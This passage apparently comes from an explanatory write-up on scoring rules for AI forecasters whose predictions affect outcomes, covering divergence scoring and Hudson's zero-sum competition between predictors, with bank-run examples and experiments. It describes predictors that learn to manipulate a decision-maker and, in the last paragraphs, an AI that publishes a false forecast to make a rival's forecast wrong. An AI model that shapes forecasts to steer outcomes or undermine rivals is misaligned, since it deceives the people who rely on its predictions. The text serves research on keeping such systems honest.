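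They propose scoring only the first term, called the divergence. Nobody knows p, but the supervisor can estimate the divergence from n independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. If a share p̂ of them are "yes", the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

Suppose the forecast probability of a run is 0.9 for each of two similar banks, and the true probability is also 0.9.

| What happens | Probability | Estimated divergence |
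|---|---|---|
| Runs at both banks | 81% | 0.01 |
| A run at one bank | 18% | −0.09 |
| No runs | 1% | 0.81 |

The average is exactly zero, as it should be for a correct forecast. Individual estimates can be far off, but a forecaster that minimises its average penalty still has the right incentive. In the newspaper example, announcing that a run was certain was the best strategy under the quadratic rule. Under this score, that announcement has an average penalty of 0.003, while announcing 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 has a penalty of zero.

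The supervisor can calculate the score without a causal graph, but the guarantee holds only if a correct forecast exists. A designer who uses the earlier d-separation condition to show that one exists still needs the right graph, because a missing arrow could make the condition appear to hold when no forecast is correct. The guarantee also requires repeated, independent outcomes. Outcomes aren't independent if depositors at the two banks talk to each other, and a single national forecast has no repeated outcomes.

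This score also serves a different purpose from path-cutting. For the linear bank with X = 1, it penalizes the path-cut forecast of 0.6 by 0.18², or about 0.032, but does not penalize the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.857. The forecaster no longer gains by making the world more predictable, but it has no incentive to leave out its own influence or to choose one self-fulfilling forecast over another.

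### Competition between predictors

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the unpredictability term without repeated outcomes. At least two predictors forecast the result of every available action, and each receives its ordinary score minus the average of the others' scores. With two predictors and squared error, the unpredictability term cancels, and each predictor's expected score is the other's (p − f)² minus its own.

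Suppose both predictors falsely give the supervisor's better measure a 20% chance. The supervisor uses the worse measure, and both predictors score zero. Now suppose one of them switches to the honest forecast of 50%. Under Hudson's "optimistic" rule, the supervisor goes by the more favourable forecast for each measure, and so uses the better one. The honest predictor scores 0.09 and its rival −0.09, so the shared false forecast is unstable.

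Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under these rules, the decision-maker takes the best action and all predictors forecast its outcome honestly. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Hudson concludes that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasts for actions the decision-maker doesn't take can still be wrong, but the decision-maker can correct this by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable actions.

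The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Training deliberately let each model learn from its effect on the decision-maker's choice. Models trained in the ordinary way became very accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

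Hudson then tried to correct models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the training signal that ran through the decision-maker's choice. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced manipulation faster and by more. These results are encouraging because blocking the signal requires knowing where it runs. But the choice of action was the only route from prediction to outcome in these experiments, so they don't test competition when there are other routes.

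The proofs make the same causal assumption and also assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson warns that the list of actions can be too coarse. If someone asks only which restaurant to choose, a prediction that they won't enjoy one might still lead them to order a cheaper dish there. Listing more specific actions reduces this influence, and Hudson shows how to search a long list efficiently. For a published forecast, the list would have to include everything depositors might do.

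If the forecast also has a direct influence, competition can even reward manipulation. Suppose two AIs publish forecasts of a run in the newspaper example, and readers react to the average. If both publish 0.9, both are right and score zero. If one publishes 0 instead, the average falls to 0.45 and the true probability of a run falls to about 0.41. Both forecasts are now badly wrong, but the AI that published 0 gains about 0.06 because it made its rival's forecast even less accurate than its own.

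Competition also doesn't penalise an omission that both predictors share. If neither predictor's model of the linear bank contains F → Y, both publish 0.78 for X = 1 and score zero. A rival whose model included the arrow could beat them, but by publishing a forecast closer to 0.857, not 0.6.
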